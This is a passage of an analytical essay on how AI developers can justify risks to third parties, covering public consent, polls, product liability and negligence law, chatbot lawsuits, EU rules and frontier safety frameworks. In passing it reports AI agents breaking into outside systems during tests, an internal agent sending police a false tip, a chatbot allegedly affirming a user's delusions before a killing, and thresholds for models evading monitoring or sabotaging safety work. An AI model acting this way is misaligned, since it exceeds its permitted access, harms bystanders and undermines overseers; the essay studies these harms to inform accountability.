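Consent might instead come from the public as a whole. Häggström rejects individual vetoes but still wants AI companies to have democratically legitimate collective consent, which he thinks would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Green similarly suggests that elected officials could act for the public, because sending everyone a detailed consent form would be impractical.

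A vote has advantages over a company's own judgement. People who disagree about a risk need a way to decide, and under a fair procedure the losing side at least has a say. They can organise, win the next election and repeal the law. A vote also partly answers the complaint about domination, because the company no longer decides alone how much danger other people should live with.

But winning a vote doesn't make a risk justifiable to the people who lost it. If a hundred million people fly and ten million live under the flight paths without flying, the passengers can win every referendum. Deciding by vote lets the combined moderate benefits to many people outweigh the injury to Jeb's arm, which the individualist restriction forbids. A majority can reasonably settle how fast planes may fly or which insurance airlines need, but it can't take away Jeb's claim to due care and compensation.

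Chung and Schiff compare five social contract theories and reach a similar conclusion about AI and public authority. They find that no single theory is sufficient, and propose combining Rousseau's emphasis on participation with Locke's protection of rights and elements from Hobbes, Rawls and Nozick.

Votes also carry less weight when nobody can reverse the result. A citizen who loses a vote on hosted models can hope to persuade her neighbours next time, but if the vote permits the release of open weights, a later majority can't recall them. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority for irreversible risks, though it's hard to say how much more. A requirement close to unanimity would bring back the problem of vetoes.

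Legislators haven't authorised a release merely because they passed no law against it, since they may not have known about it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban AI able to surpass human cognition and resist shutdown. It would also pause "advanced" development until a new federal regulator set safety rules. Under such a law, a developer could cite the regulator's rules as a decision by elected officials or their appointees, which would be much closer to collective consent than a company's own policy.

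### The Statement on Superintelligence

The clearest public demand for collective consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the first signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

The statement calls for a ban on building such systems until scientists broadly agree that developers can build them safely and keep them under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who complains that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." By June 2026, a page on the institute's website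 showed about 134,000 signatures.

Requiring both conditions makes sense. Public support isn't enough, because a majority might support a system out of ignorance of its dangers. Scientific agreement that a system is controllable isn't enough either, because scientists have no special authority to decide whether other people should have to live with it. The statement's proposed prohibition would also make companies wait for public support when nobody agrees, whereas without a law they can continue until the public stops them.

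However, the statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in", which is the hardest part. It could mean 60 percent of Americans or 90 percent of the world's population, and the statement doesn't specify who would measure it. The signatures can't stand in for a vote, because they come from people who chose to sign, and 134,000 is less than 0.002 percent of humanity. They are better evidence of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. According to thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers wanted to make that common knowledge. The statement also doesn't directly address an ordinary release, such as a somewhat better coding model.

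### What polls can license

Polls include people who might not sign an open letter. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, found that 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns on this issue and briefly described the terms to respondents first, which could have affected their answers.

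The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports similar unease in an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Sixty-four percent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

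But a government could cite polls of the same public to justify either pausing AI development or speeding it up. A Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters found 68 percent in favour of the Sanders and Casar bill and 25 percent against, according to Common Dreams. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey from the same month, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. These views are consistent, since the bill would ban only one kind of AI and pause other advanced work temporarily.

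People's use of AI is also poor evidence that they accept its risks, because someone can find a chatbot useful at work and still object to what its developer is doing to everyone else. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, in which 57 percent of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 50 percent thought it was good for them personally. Those figures total 107 percent, so at least 7 percent must believe both.

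None of these polls covered a particular release, with its risks, safeguards and alternatives. Respondents also didn't have to listen to anyone who would bear the consequences of their answers. A poll can refute a company's claim to have public support, but even a very favourable one would be a weak justification for endangering people. A better procedure would involve the public while developers can still change the design or choose a safer form of release, instead of asking people to accept or reject a finished model.

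Elections have their own difficulties. About four in ten respondents to the Associated Press survey trusted neither major American party on AI. Voters choose a candidate for many reasons at once, so a victory is seldom a clear decision about AI, let alone about one company's model. Data centres were a prominent issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns, but someone who votes against one nearby hasn't expressed a view on publishing a model's weights.

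### People who had no vote

Even a well-run American referendum would include only about 4 percent of the world's population. People in other countries would bear the same risk from an engineered pandemic without having had a vote, as would children and people not yet born.

Governments can agree to some risks on behalf of their citizens, by treaty or by letting a company operate in their country, but only if they know about them. Australia had no chance to accept or refuse OpenAI's agent before it entered the Medicare portal. An American law permitting the experiment would not have given Australia a reason to accept the result.

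National rules also protect people unevenly when users in one country can harm people in another. In October, xAI had further restrictions on Grok's separate app for users in Britain. Those restrictions make it harder for people in Britain to misuse the app, but a woman in Leeds also has to worry about users in countries without them. She can't vote in those countries, but she can ask xAI to justify not applying the same restrictions everywhere, if doing so would place little burden on anyone with a legitimate use for the app.

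## What consumer product norms assume, and where they fail third parties

People who had no say in a product's release can still sue if it harms them, and for most goods that threat is a large part of what protects third parties. A company can sell a ladder or a blender without prior permission, but it has to meet any safety standards that apply, warn buyers about dangers they might miss, recall the product if it proves dangerous and pay for injuries that a defect causes. American agencies can set standards and pursue recalls for household goods and vehicles, which, as Ramakrishnan points out, also gives those manufacturers a reason to test for risks and disclose them. Frontier AI developers have mostly been able to sell first and answer for harm later too, but with much less supervision.

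### Three kinds of defect

Product liability is the branch of tort law that deals with injuries from defective goods. It recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect: one item departs from its design, like a ladder with a cracked rung. The maker has to pay even if its quality control was excellent.
- A design defect: the maker built every item as intended, but the design itself is too dangerous, like a ladder that folds when someone leans to the left.
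- A warning defect: the maker left out a warning or instruction that would have made the product reasonably safe.

Manufacturing defects hardly arise with AI models, because all the copies are the same. Warnings mostly help the people who read them. If an image editor warns users that digitally undressing strangers may distress those strangers, the warning doesn't help the people in the photos. So a third party's claim will usually allege a design defect.

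Courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This suits a blender that explodes, because consumers can tell without an expert that it is defective. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, and considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. The California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reprints is generous to victims because it puts the burden of proof on the company for the hardest question. Once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the plaintiff wins unless the company proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

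Strict liability for defective products began as protection for buyers. California's supreme court extended it to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), after a nearly new Rambler swerved across the road and hit an oncoming car. The people in the other car had bought nothing from American Motors, but the court let them sue on the same terms as the Rambler's owner. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because they have no chance to inspect the car or choose a reputable make.

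But a right to sue is of little use if the test for a defect leaves out the person suing. People hurt in the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim, partly because they couldn't show that the fertiliser "was less safe than would be expected by a farmer". Ramakrishnan cites the case to show how the consumer-expectations test can go wrong, since the farmer wasn't the one who got hurt. Grok's image editor would easily pass the same test, because users who asked it to undress a stranger got what they expected.

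The risk-utility test is better for third parties, because a court can weigh the harm to the women in the pictures against the very small value of that use. But Ramakrishnan warns that judges' habit of thinking about consumers can carry over into this test and even into ordinary negligence claims. He thinks this has happened in cases about guns.

### The Hand formula

Negligence is older than product liability and applies to almost any risky activity. The best-known statement of what it requires comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happened (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

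B < P × L.

Suppose a developer is about to test a model's hacking skills on computers that still have a route to the internet. Closing the route would cost $200,000 in engineering time and delay. If the route stays open, there is a 5 percent chance that the model gets out and does $10 million of damage to other companies. The expected damage is

0.05 × 10,000,000 = 500,000 dollars,

so leaving the route open is negligent. The calculation assumes that closing it removes the danger completely. If it only lowered the chance from 5 percent to 4 percent, it would prevent $100,000 of expected damage, and the developer could reasonably spend the money on something more effective.

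Juries seldom see such figures. Under California's negligence instruction, jurors just decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Common practice in an industry doesn't settle the question. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a court in 1932 found a tugboat's owner negligent for not fitting a working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one, but the court reasoned that a radio cost very little compared with the cargo.

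The formula gives a stranger's loss the same weight as the company's own, which makes it fairer to third parties than a test based on what customers expect. But if removing a danger costs more than the expected harm, the company can leave the danger in place without compensating the people it injures.

### Buyers who choose, and harm with limits

All of this works tolerably well for blenders because of some facts about blenders that people rarely need to mention. The buyer chooses the product and bears most of the risk. The harm has limits, companies learn from early failures, they can recall what they sold, and they have enough money to pay the victims. Each of these is at least partly false of frontier models. (They aren't always true of ordinary goods. Asbestos killed people decades after they had breathed it in, and it drove dozens of manufacturers into bankruptcy.)

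A driver who wants a safer car can pay more for one, so manufacturers can make money from safety. That motive is weaker when the danger falls on people who aren't customers. It can even be reversed, because some customers prefer a model that refuses less and can cancel their subscriptions. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to make a model less willing to produce pornographic images. The change would protect people who never agreed to appear in them, but it would also frustrate customers whose requests are lawful. Training an open-weight model not to help someone start a pandemic could likewise make it less useful for legitimate biology.

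The harm from an ordinary product is limited partly because it happens gradually. A faulty blender can injure the people in one kitchen. If a company sells ten thousand of them, the injuries happen one at a time, and the company usually learns of the fault long before the last one. A flaw in an AI model is present everywhere the model is used from the first day, and one person who exploits it could in principle hurt millions.

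### Learning from failures, and recalls

Selling first and correcting later is a reasonable policy if early failures are small and somebody notices them. The rogue agents of 2026 have mostly caused small failures, but the companies were slow to notice them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in visa applications for the State Department and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete and nobody processed them, and the police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic told the authorities months later, apparently because it found the incidents only when it reviewed its logs. The White House then ordered frontier companies to disclose such incidents immediately and help the organisations affected.

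People have learned something from these failures. We would also learn a lot from a first failure that killed a great many people, but nobody would choose to learn that way.

Lawsuits are also supposed to help with learning, since lawyers who investigate a crash sometimes uncover a fault that leads to a recall. With AI, they can also discourage learning. Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If somebody uses a hosted model in a cyberattack, the developer's logs may prove it, but if the attacker used a downloaded copy, the victims may never be able to show which model it was. Publishing the weights is therefore more dangerous but legally safer for the developer, though the decision to publish could itself be challenged as careless.

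Consumer product norms assume that defective products can be recalled, and hosted models meet this assumption better than they meet the others. A car manufacturer has to write to owners and hope they bring the car in, while a developer can replace a hosted model for every user in an afternoon. But the developer can't recall published weights or what users have already learned from a hosted model.

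### A company that can't pay

Liability works as a deterrent only up to the amount a company has to lose. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause a $200 billion disaster. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table is calculated from Ramakrishnan's figures, with an added row for no programme. It assumes strict liability, so the developer owes damages however careful it was, but it can't pay more than it has.

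| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected payout | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

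The comprehensive programme is best for everyone together, because its safety costs and expected harm total $400 million, compared with just over $2 billion for the basic one. But the developer does best with the basic programme. Moving to the advanced one would cost the developer an extra $40 million and save it only $25 million, even though it would spare other people $1 billion of expected harm.

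Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule does better here, because a developer that takes reasonable care can escape liability altogether. His figures support this if the courts would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer then pays $50 million for it and owes nothing after a disaster, which is cheaper than the basic programme's $60 million. But if the courts require the comprehensive programme, at $200 million, the developer goes back to the basic one, because it has so little to lose that breaking the standard is cheaper than meeting it.

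Large developers now have more to lose. In this example, a developer with more than $37.5 billion would choose the comprehensive programme even under strict liability. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. (It had also committed itself to roughly $800 billion of spending on computing, so victims might not be the only people with a claim on the money.)

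The gap reopens when the disaster is bigger. Reducing the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $5 billion to society, but only $131 million to a company that can lose at most $131 billion. Shareholders could also lose the value of the business, which would probably top $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Including that loss raises the company's figure to about $1 billion, still only a fifth of the benefit to society.

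Insurance could close some of the gap, because an insurer that has to pay for disasters will charge careless customers more. But in its 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could underwrite a catastrophe, and says it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, which quotes the prospectus, compares this with the early days of insurance against hacking. Insurers first excluded that risk from their ordinary policies and later sold separate cover for it, and they have started doing the same with AI.

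Insurers have been cautious about how much cover they offer. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of about $300 million for emerging AI risks. That would pay for 0.15 percent of the damage from the disaster in Ramakrishnan's example.

Governments have faced this problem before with nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues explain that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a reactor accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can count on quick payment up to that amount, but the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

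### A user's son, and a user's mother

The first important American ruling on chatbots concerned a user. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case go ahead and held that the chatbot was a product under product liability law. According to Ramakrishnan, the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. By October, Kahn was reporting that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy.

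Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. A Missouri appeals court has said that a ride-hailing app does. A California trial court said that social media platforms don't, but it let negligence claims against them continue.

The killing of Suzanne Adams is a test case for harm to third parties. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her in August 2025 at the home they shared in Connecticut, then killed himself. He had been confiding in ChatGPT for months. The lawsuits allege that it told him he wasn't crazy and confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. When he noticed that her printer blinked as he walked past, it allegedly told him the printer was a surveillance device. Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* describes two suits: a bank acting for Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court on 11 December 2025,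 and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court on 29 December.

OpenAI tried to stop the second suit by arguing that it duplicated the first, but the federal judge refused in April 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that a model might encourage delusions that lead a user to hurt someone else without encouraging self-harm, so the answer in one case wouldn't necessarily settle the other. The distinction is useful to developers as well as courts, because a company could train a model to recognise suicidal users and still do nothing to protect the people those users fear.

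The consumer-expectations test suits the claim by Adams's estate poorly because she had no expectations of the chatbot. The risk-utility test is more promising. A chatbot that agrees with a frightened man that his mother is plotting against him provides no obvious benefit by doing so, and a safer design would not do it. The estate also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation into a week to launch before Google. That allegation concerns the company's conduct, so it fits a negligence claim better than a design-defect claim.

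In other cases, users allegedly caused the harm on purpose. Victims of the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI in federal court. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argued in October that AI chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November the company was again asking the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband.

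If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT only supplied facts, the Florida case resembles the locksmith's evening class, and the company's responsibility depends largely on what it could have noticed. If ChatGPT produced a personalised plan, that would be much harder to defend as general knowledge.

State governments have mostly approached the problem through consumer law, which again puts users at the centre. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). A company can mislead its customers about danger, but OpenAI made no claims to Suzanne Adams, a third party, that could have misled her.

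### The European directive

The European Union has settled some of these points by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, expressly counts as a product. Anyone who is injured can claim, whether or not they were using the product. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, and people can also claim for damage to private property and the loss of private data.

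A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The recitals refer to what the public at large is entitled to expect, and the public includes the people in the photographs as well as the people editing them, so the standard is broader than the consumer-expectations test it resembles. A company's liability also doesn't shrink because a third party's act contributed to the damage, as long as the product was defective too. X's suggestion that the blame belongs to the users who typed the prompts therefore would not reduce its liability for a defective product.

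The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

The directive still leaves large gaps for third parties. Only natural persons can claim, so a European company in Hugging Face's position couldn't. Financial loss and invasions of privacy aren't enough by themselves. If strangers circulate sexual images of a woman, she might have a claim if she becomes ill, but probably not if she is humiliated without becoming ill. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It can cover a system that a developer builds for its own use, but only if the developer uses it commercially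 in the EU, which might exclude an internal agent that runs in California. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made claims based on fault easier, but Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, a tiger's owner must compensate anyone it mauls, however good the fence was. Kahn uses a similar example to explain why strict liability has become popular as a way to restrain AI companies. Ramakrishnan is the most thorough critic of applying it to frontier models in general, and his main objection concerns third parties who benefit from the models.

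Suppose a careful release would earn its developer $20 million, bring other people $100 million in benefits and cause $50 million of harm that no precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $30 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold it, even though the release would leave society $70 million better off overall. Under negligence, the developer can release the model as long as a court would consider the release reasonable. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that one of its students later steals from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone thinks the developer should have to compensate the victim just because its model taught the thief well.

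The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who has made the fullest case for strict liability, thinks the government should subsidise the benefits and still make the developer pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change particular decisions. If a user asks for code that is probably innocent but could hurt someone, a strictly liable developer still does better by refusing, however large the subsidy.

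The argument about benefits is good economics, but it leaves the person with $50 million of injuries without a remedy. A risk may be justifiable to the people who bear it only if they are compensated. Ramakrishnan says he concentrates on preventing harm and providing benefits, and mostly leaves aside what is fair between the injurer and the injured. One reason he gives is that when the danger is something like a biological catastrophe, the total harm and benefit may matter much more than fairness between the parties.

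Weil criticizes negligence law because it covers failures to take precautions but not activities that nobody knows how to make safe. He argues that if a model does something current science can't predict or prevent, the developer hasn't failed to take any reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. In an English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play it there. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent, which isn't surprising, since a jury might well ask why the developer released the model.

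Weil also points out that a victim must prove the carelessness caused the injury. If a developer skipped a safety test, the victim must show that the test would have revealed the problem and changed what happened. This can be very difficult with a system that nobody fully understands. Ramakrishnan accepts the difficulty but expects judges to relax the rule, as they did for people with asbestos-related cancers who couldn't identify whose asbestos had made them ill. He would also let victims reach a jury by showing that a model had clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a delusion, without further evidence of what the company did wrong.

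The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the Statement on Superintelligence, has drafted bills for both of the stricter approaches. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage could be met cumulatively over a year. Developers could not argue in their defence that the model acted on its own. Businesses that merely use or resell a model would be exempt, and contracts that make them cover the developer's liability would be void. The institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims can't be expected to prove carelessness when all the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

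The institute avoids most of Ramakrishnan's objections about programming lessons by limiting the bill to catastrophes. Under the usual American rules, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous, so courts would find it harder to impose strict liability as dangerous models became more widespread. The bill also solves this problem, because a legislature can declare that strict liability applies.

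But the bill imposes strict liability in just the cases where a developer is least likely to be able to pay. It doesn't require developers to carry insurance or set money aside, so after the worst disasters the victims might win their case and collect very little. Requiring developers to hold assets or buy insurance up to a fixed amount would improve the bill, even if no amount would cover every possible loss.

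The second bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would declare frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. Ramakrishnan worries that product liability leads juries to focus on the finished product and overlook how the company tested and monitored it. The bill addresses this by having courts consider the quality of the testing, the security around the weights and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model. A developer would have to keep its records for at least six years, and a court could count missing records against the developer.

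These additions are sensible, although with them the inquiry looks a lot like negligence. The bill still focuses on customers. A developer can be liable for failing to warn distributors, deployers and end users, but the section on warnings doesn't mention anyone else, including Hugging Face and the managers of the Medicare portal, who needed the warning.

American product law has a wider gap, because it applies only when someone sells or distributes a product. Ramakrishnan lists cases it misses, such as when a thief steals badly guarded weights or a company's internal agent hurts someone outside the company. Negligence law covers both, but it seldom gives people a remedy for purely financial or emotional harm. That would leave out many of the women in the Grok pictures, unless they can sue on some other ground. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts close this gap by imposing a duty on developers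 to take care that their agents don't do anything that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

For limited harm, Ramakrishnan's version of negligence, with the malfunction rule and the wider duty, seems the better general scheme, because it covers every form of deployment and doesn't penalize developers for making useful models. But people harmed by a careful developer's model get no compensation. Neither kind of liability is adequate for the largest harms, and Ramakrishnan doesn't claim otherwise. He concludes that governments or independent experts urgently need the power to check developers' work beforehand.

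### Products that need approval first

Some ordinary products already need permission before they reach the public. A new drug goes through trials on small, then larger, groups of volunteers before a regulator decides whether its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts the typical time to get through the American or European process at seven to eight years. An aircraft manufacturer must get its design certified before airlines can carry passengers in the aircraft. The onboard software must follow standards that let the manufacturer trace each requirement to the finished code and the tests.

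Drug approval and aircraft certification both reverse the burden of proof. They exist because some assumptions behind ordinary product rules fail. Patients can't tell by looking whether a drug works, and passengers can't inspect an engine. Aircraft certification is closer to what third parties need, because a design unlikely to crash protects people like Jeb as well as the passengers. Drug regulators mostly weigh a patient's risks against the same patient's benefits.

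Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks governments should model AI regulation on agencies such as the American aviation regulator. He proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. Amodei has an interest in whether this is adopted, since his company is among those that could best afford the tests, but the proposal would also give the government power over its products.

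The comparison is imperfect in ways that affect how such a system would work. In guidance for large aircraft, American regulators ask manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, meaning roughly one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can work towards such a figure because they know how often the parts fail and how the failures combine. Nobody can calculate a comparable number for a frontier model. Models also lack the list of approved uses that comes with a drug. And a process as slow as the one for drugs would in effect be a ban, because a model that had to wait seven years would be obsolete long before anyone could use it.

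The reliability of an approval also depends on who does the checking. The American regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the whole fleet, but they couldn't withdraw an AI model in the same way once its weights were public.

A rule limited to Amodei's four dangers wouldn't have covered Grok's image editor, so the women in the pictures would still have to rely on the courts or a separate law. A rule that applied only at release wouldn't have protected Hugging Face either, because OpenAI's models broke in during a test. Aircraft manufacturers need permission even for test flights before certification, and they keep those flights away from crowded places. To protect third parties, AI developers would likewise need approval before first running a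 dangerous model with tools and any possible route to other people's computers.

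## How frontier developers decide what to release

Frontier developers put their models through something like an approval process before release, but they wrote the rules themselves and mostly judge their own compliance. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards that each dangerous capability requires before deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had one.

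The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers have started to rely on them. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

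### From test results to a decision

The companies use different terms for much the same procedure. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. Staff and outside experts first test what the model can do, often using a version without safeguards, because an attacker might find a way around them. They compare the results with a threshold in its framework. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as separate programs called classifiers that block dangerous requests, and has people try to break them. Staff then estimate the remaining risk, and the company's leaders decide whether to release the model to everyone, to a few customers or to nobody.

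The thresholds describe what a model can do, because developers can test that more easily than they can predict how people will use it. The table simplifies some of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet the Californian and European rules.

| Danger | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
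| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one | Gives novices meaningful help to create one, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Replaces scarce experts, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people |
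| Cyberattacks | None | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person's help |
| Loss of control | Has enough access and skill that it could plausibly sabotage later safety work | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring |

OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from 2021 tools, so a model can meet the threshold even if last year's model was nearly as helpful. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress, because the other dangers might then develop very quickly.

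OpenAI also still uses its older *Preparedness Framework*, under which a model can reach a "High" or a "Critical" level of capability. The company can't deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

Tests can understate what a model can do, because users may later find better ways of prompting it or connect it to better tools. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as a lower bound. If its staff can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the company may act as though it has. Toxicologists allow for uncertainty in the same way, but they use a numerical safety margin and OpenAI doesn't.

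### Safety cases and acceptable risk

Developers increasingly have to argue that a model is safe enough, as well as report test results. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument, based on inability, control and alignment. For an agent that can use the internet, a developer might argue that the agent can't break into other people's systems, that isolation and monitoring would stop it if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try. The inability argument is the easiest to check, but it no longer holds once models become good at hacking. The developer then has to rely on its own precautions and on predictions about how the model will behave.

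In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind committed to reviewing a safety case before the external launch of any model that had reached one of its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but the company doesn't promise to meet that standard in every case. It dropped an earlier unconditional commitment in February 2026, mostly for reasons to do with its competitors.

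The EU's code comes closer to requiring what third parties are owed. A developer that goes ahead with a model must tell the AI Office in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. OpenAI says it documents both. For a model with blocked virology skills, one such condition might be someone publishing a reliable way around the block. This is a real justification, given in advance, which a ladder manufacturer never has to write. But the developer gives it to a regulator, and the people at risk may never see it.

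Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a number for how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer said it would tolerate at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year that its models contribute to an attack that kills a thousand people. Outsiders could ask why the limit wasn't one in a million, work out that ten developers at the same limit would together create a risk of about one in a thousand per year, and notice if the limit were higher the next year. They can't do this with a phrase like "sufficiently minimise". Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining their tolerance for risk.

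Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how to set or measure such a limit for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature for unsolved problems at each stage of managing risk, including how developers set criteria for acceptable risk and decide on deployment. It notes that most AI standards date from the time of narrow systems, and that scientists lack a stable consensus on newer systems. It also finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. The survey deliberately offers no solutions, but it separates problems that need more science from cases where people agree on what to do and don't do it. A developer can't use scientific uncertainty to excuse the second kind.

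The frameworks also leave out most of the harm that third parties have suffered so far. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves the rest to its usage rules. The Grok images would not have come close to either standard. Sixty separate murders that a chatbot helped to plan would not have either, because each would be its own incident. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm avoids this problem by adding up deaths over a year. A developer may have good reasons to give the largest dangers their own procedure, but passing that procedure doesn't justify the smaller harms.

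### Who decides and who can check

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises company leadership, which makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. At both companies, the people who decide are also responsible for the business.

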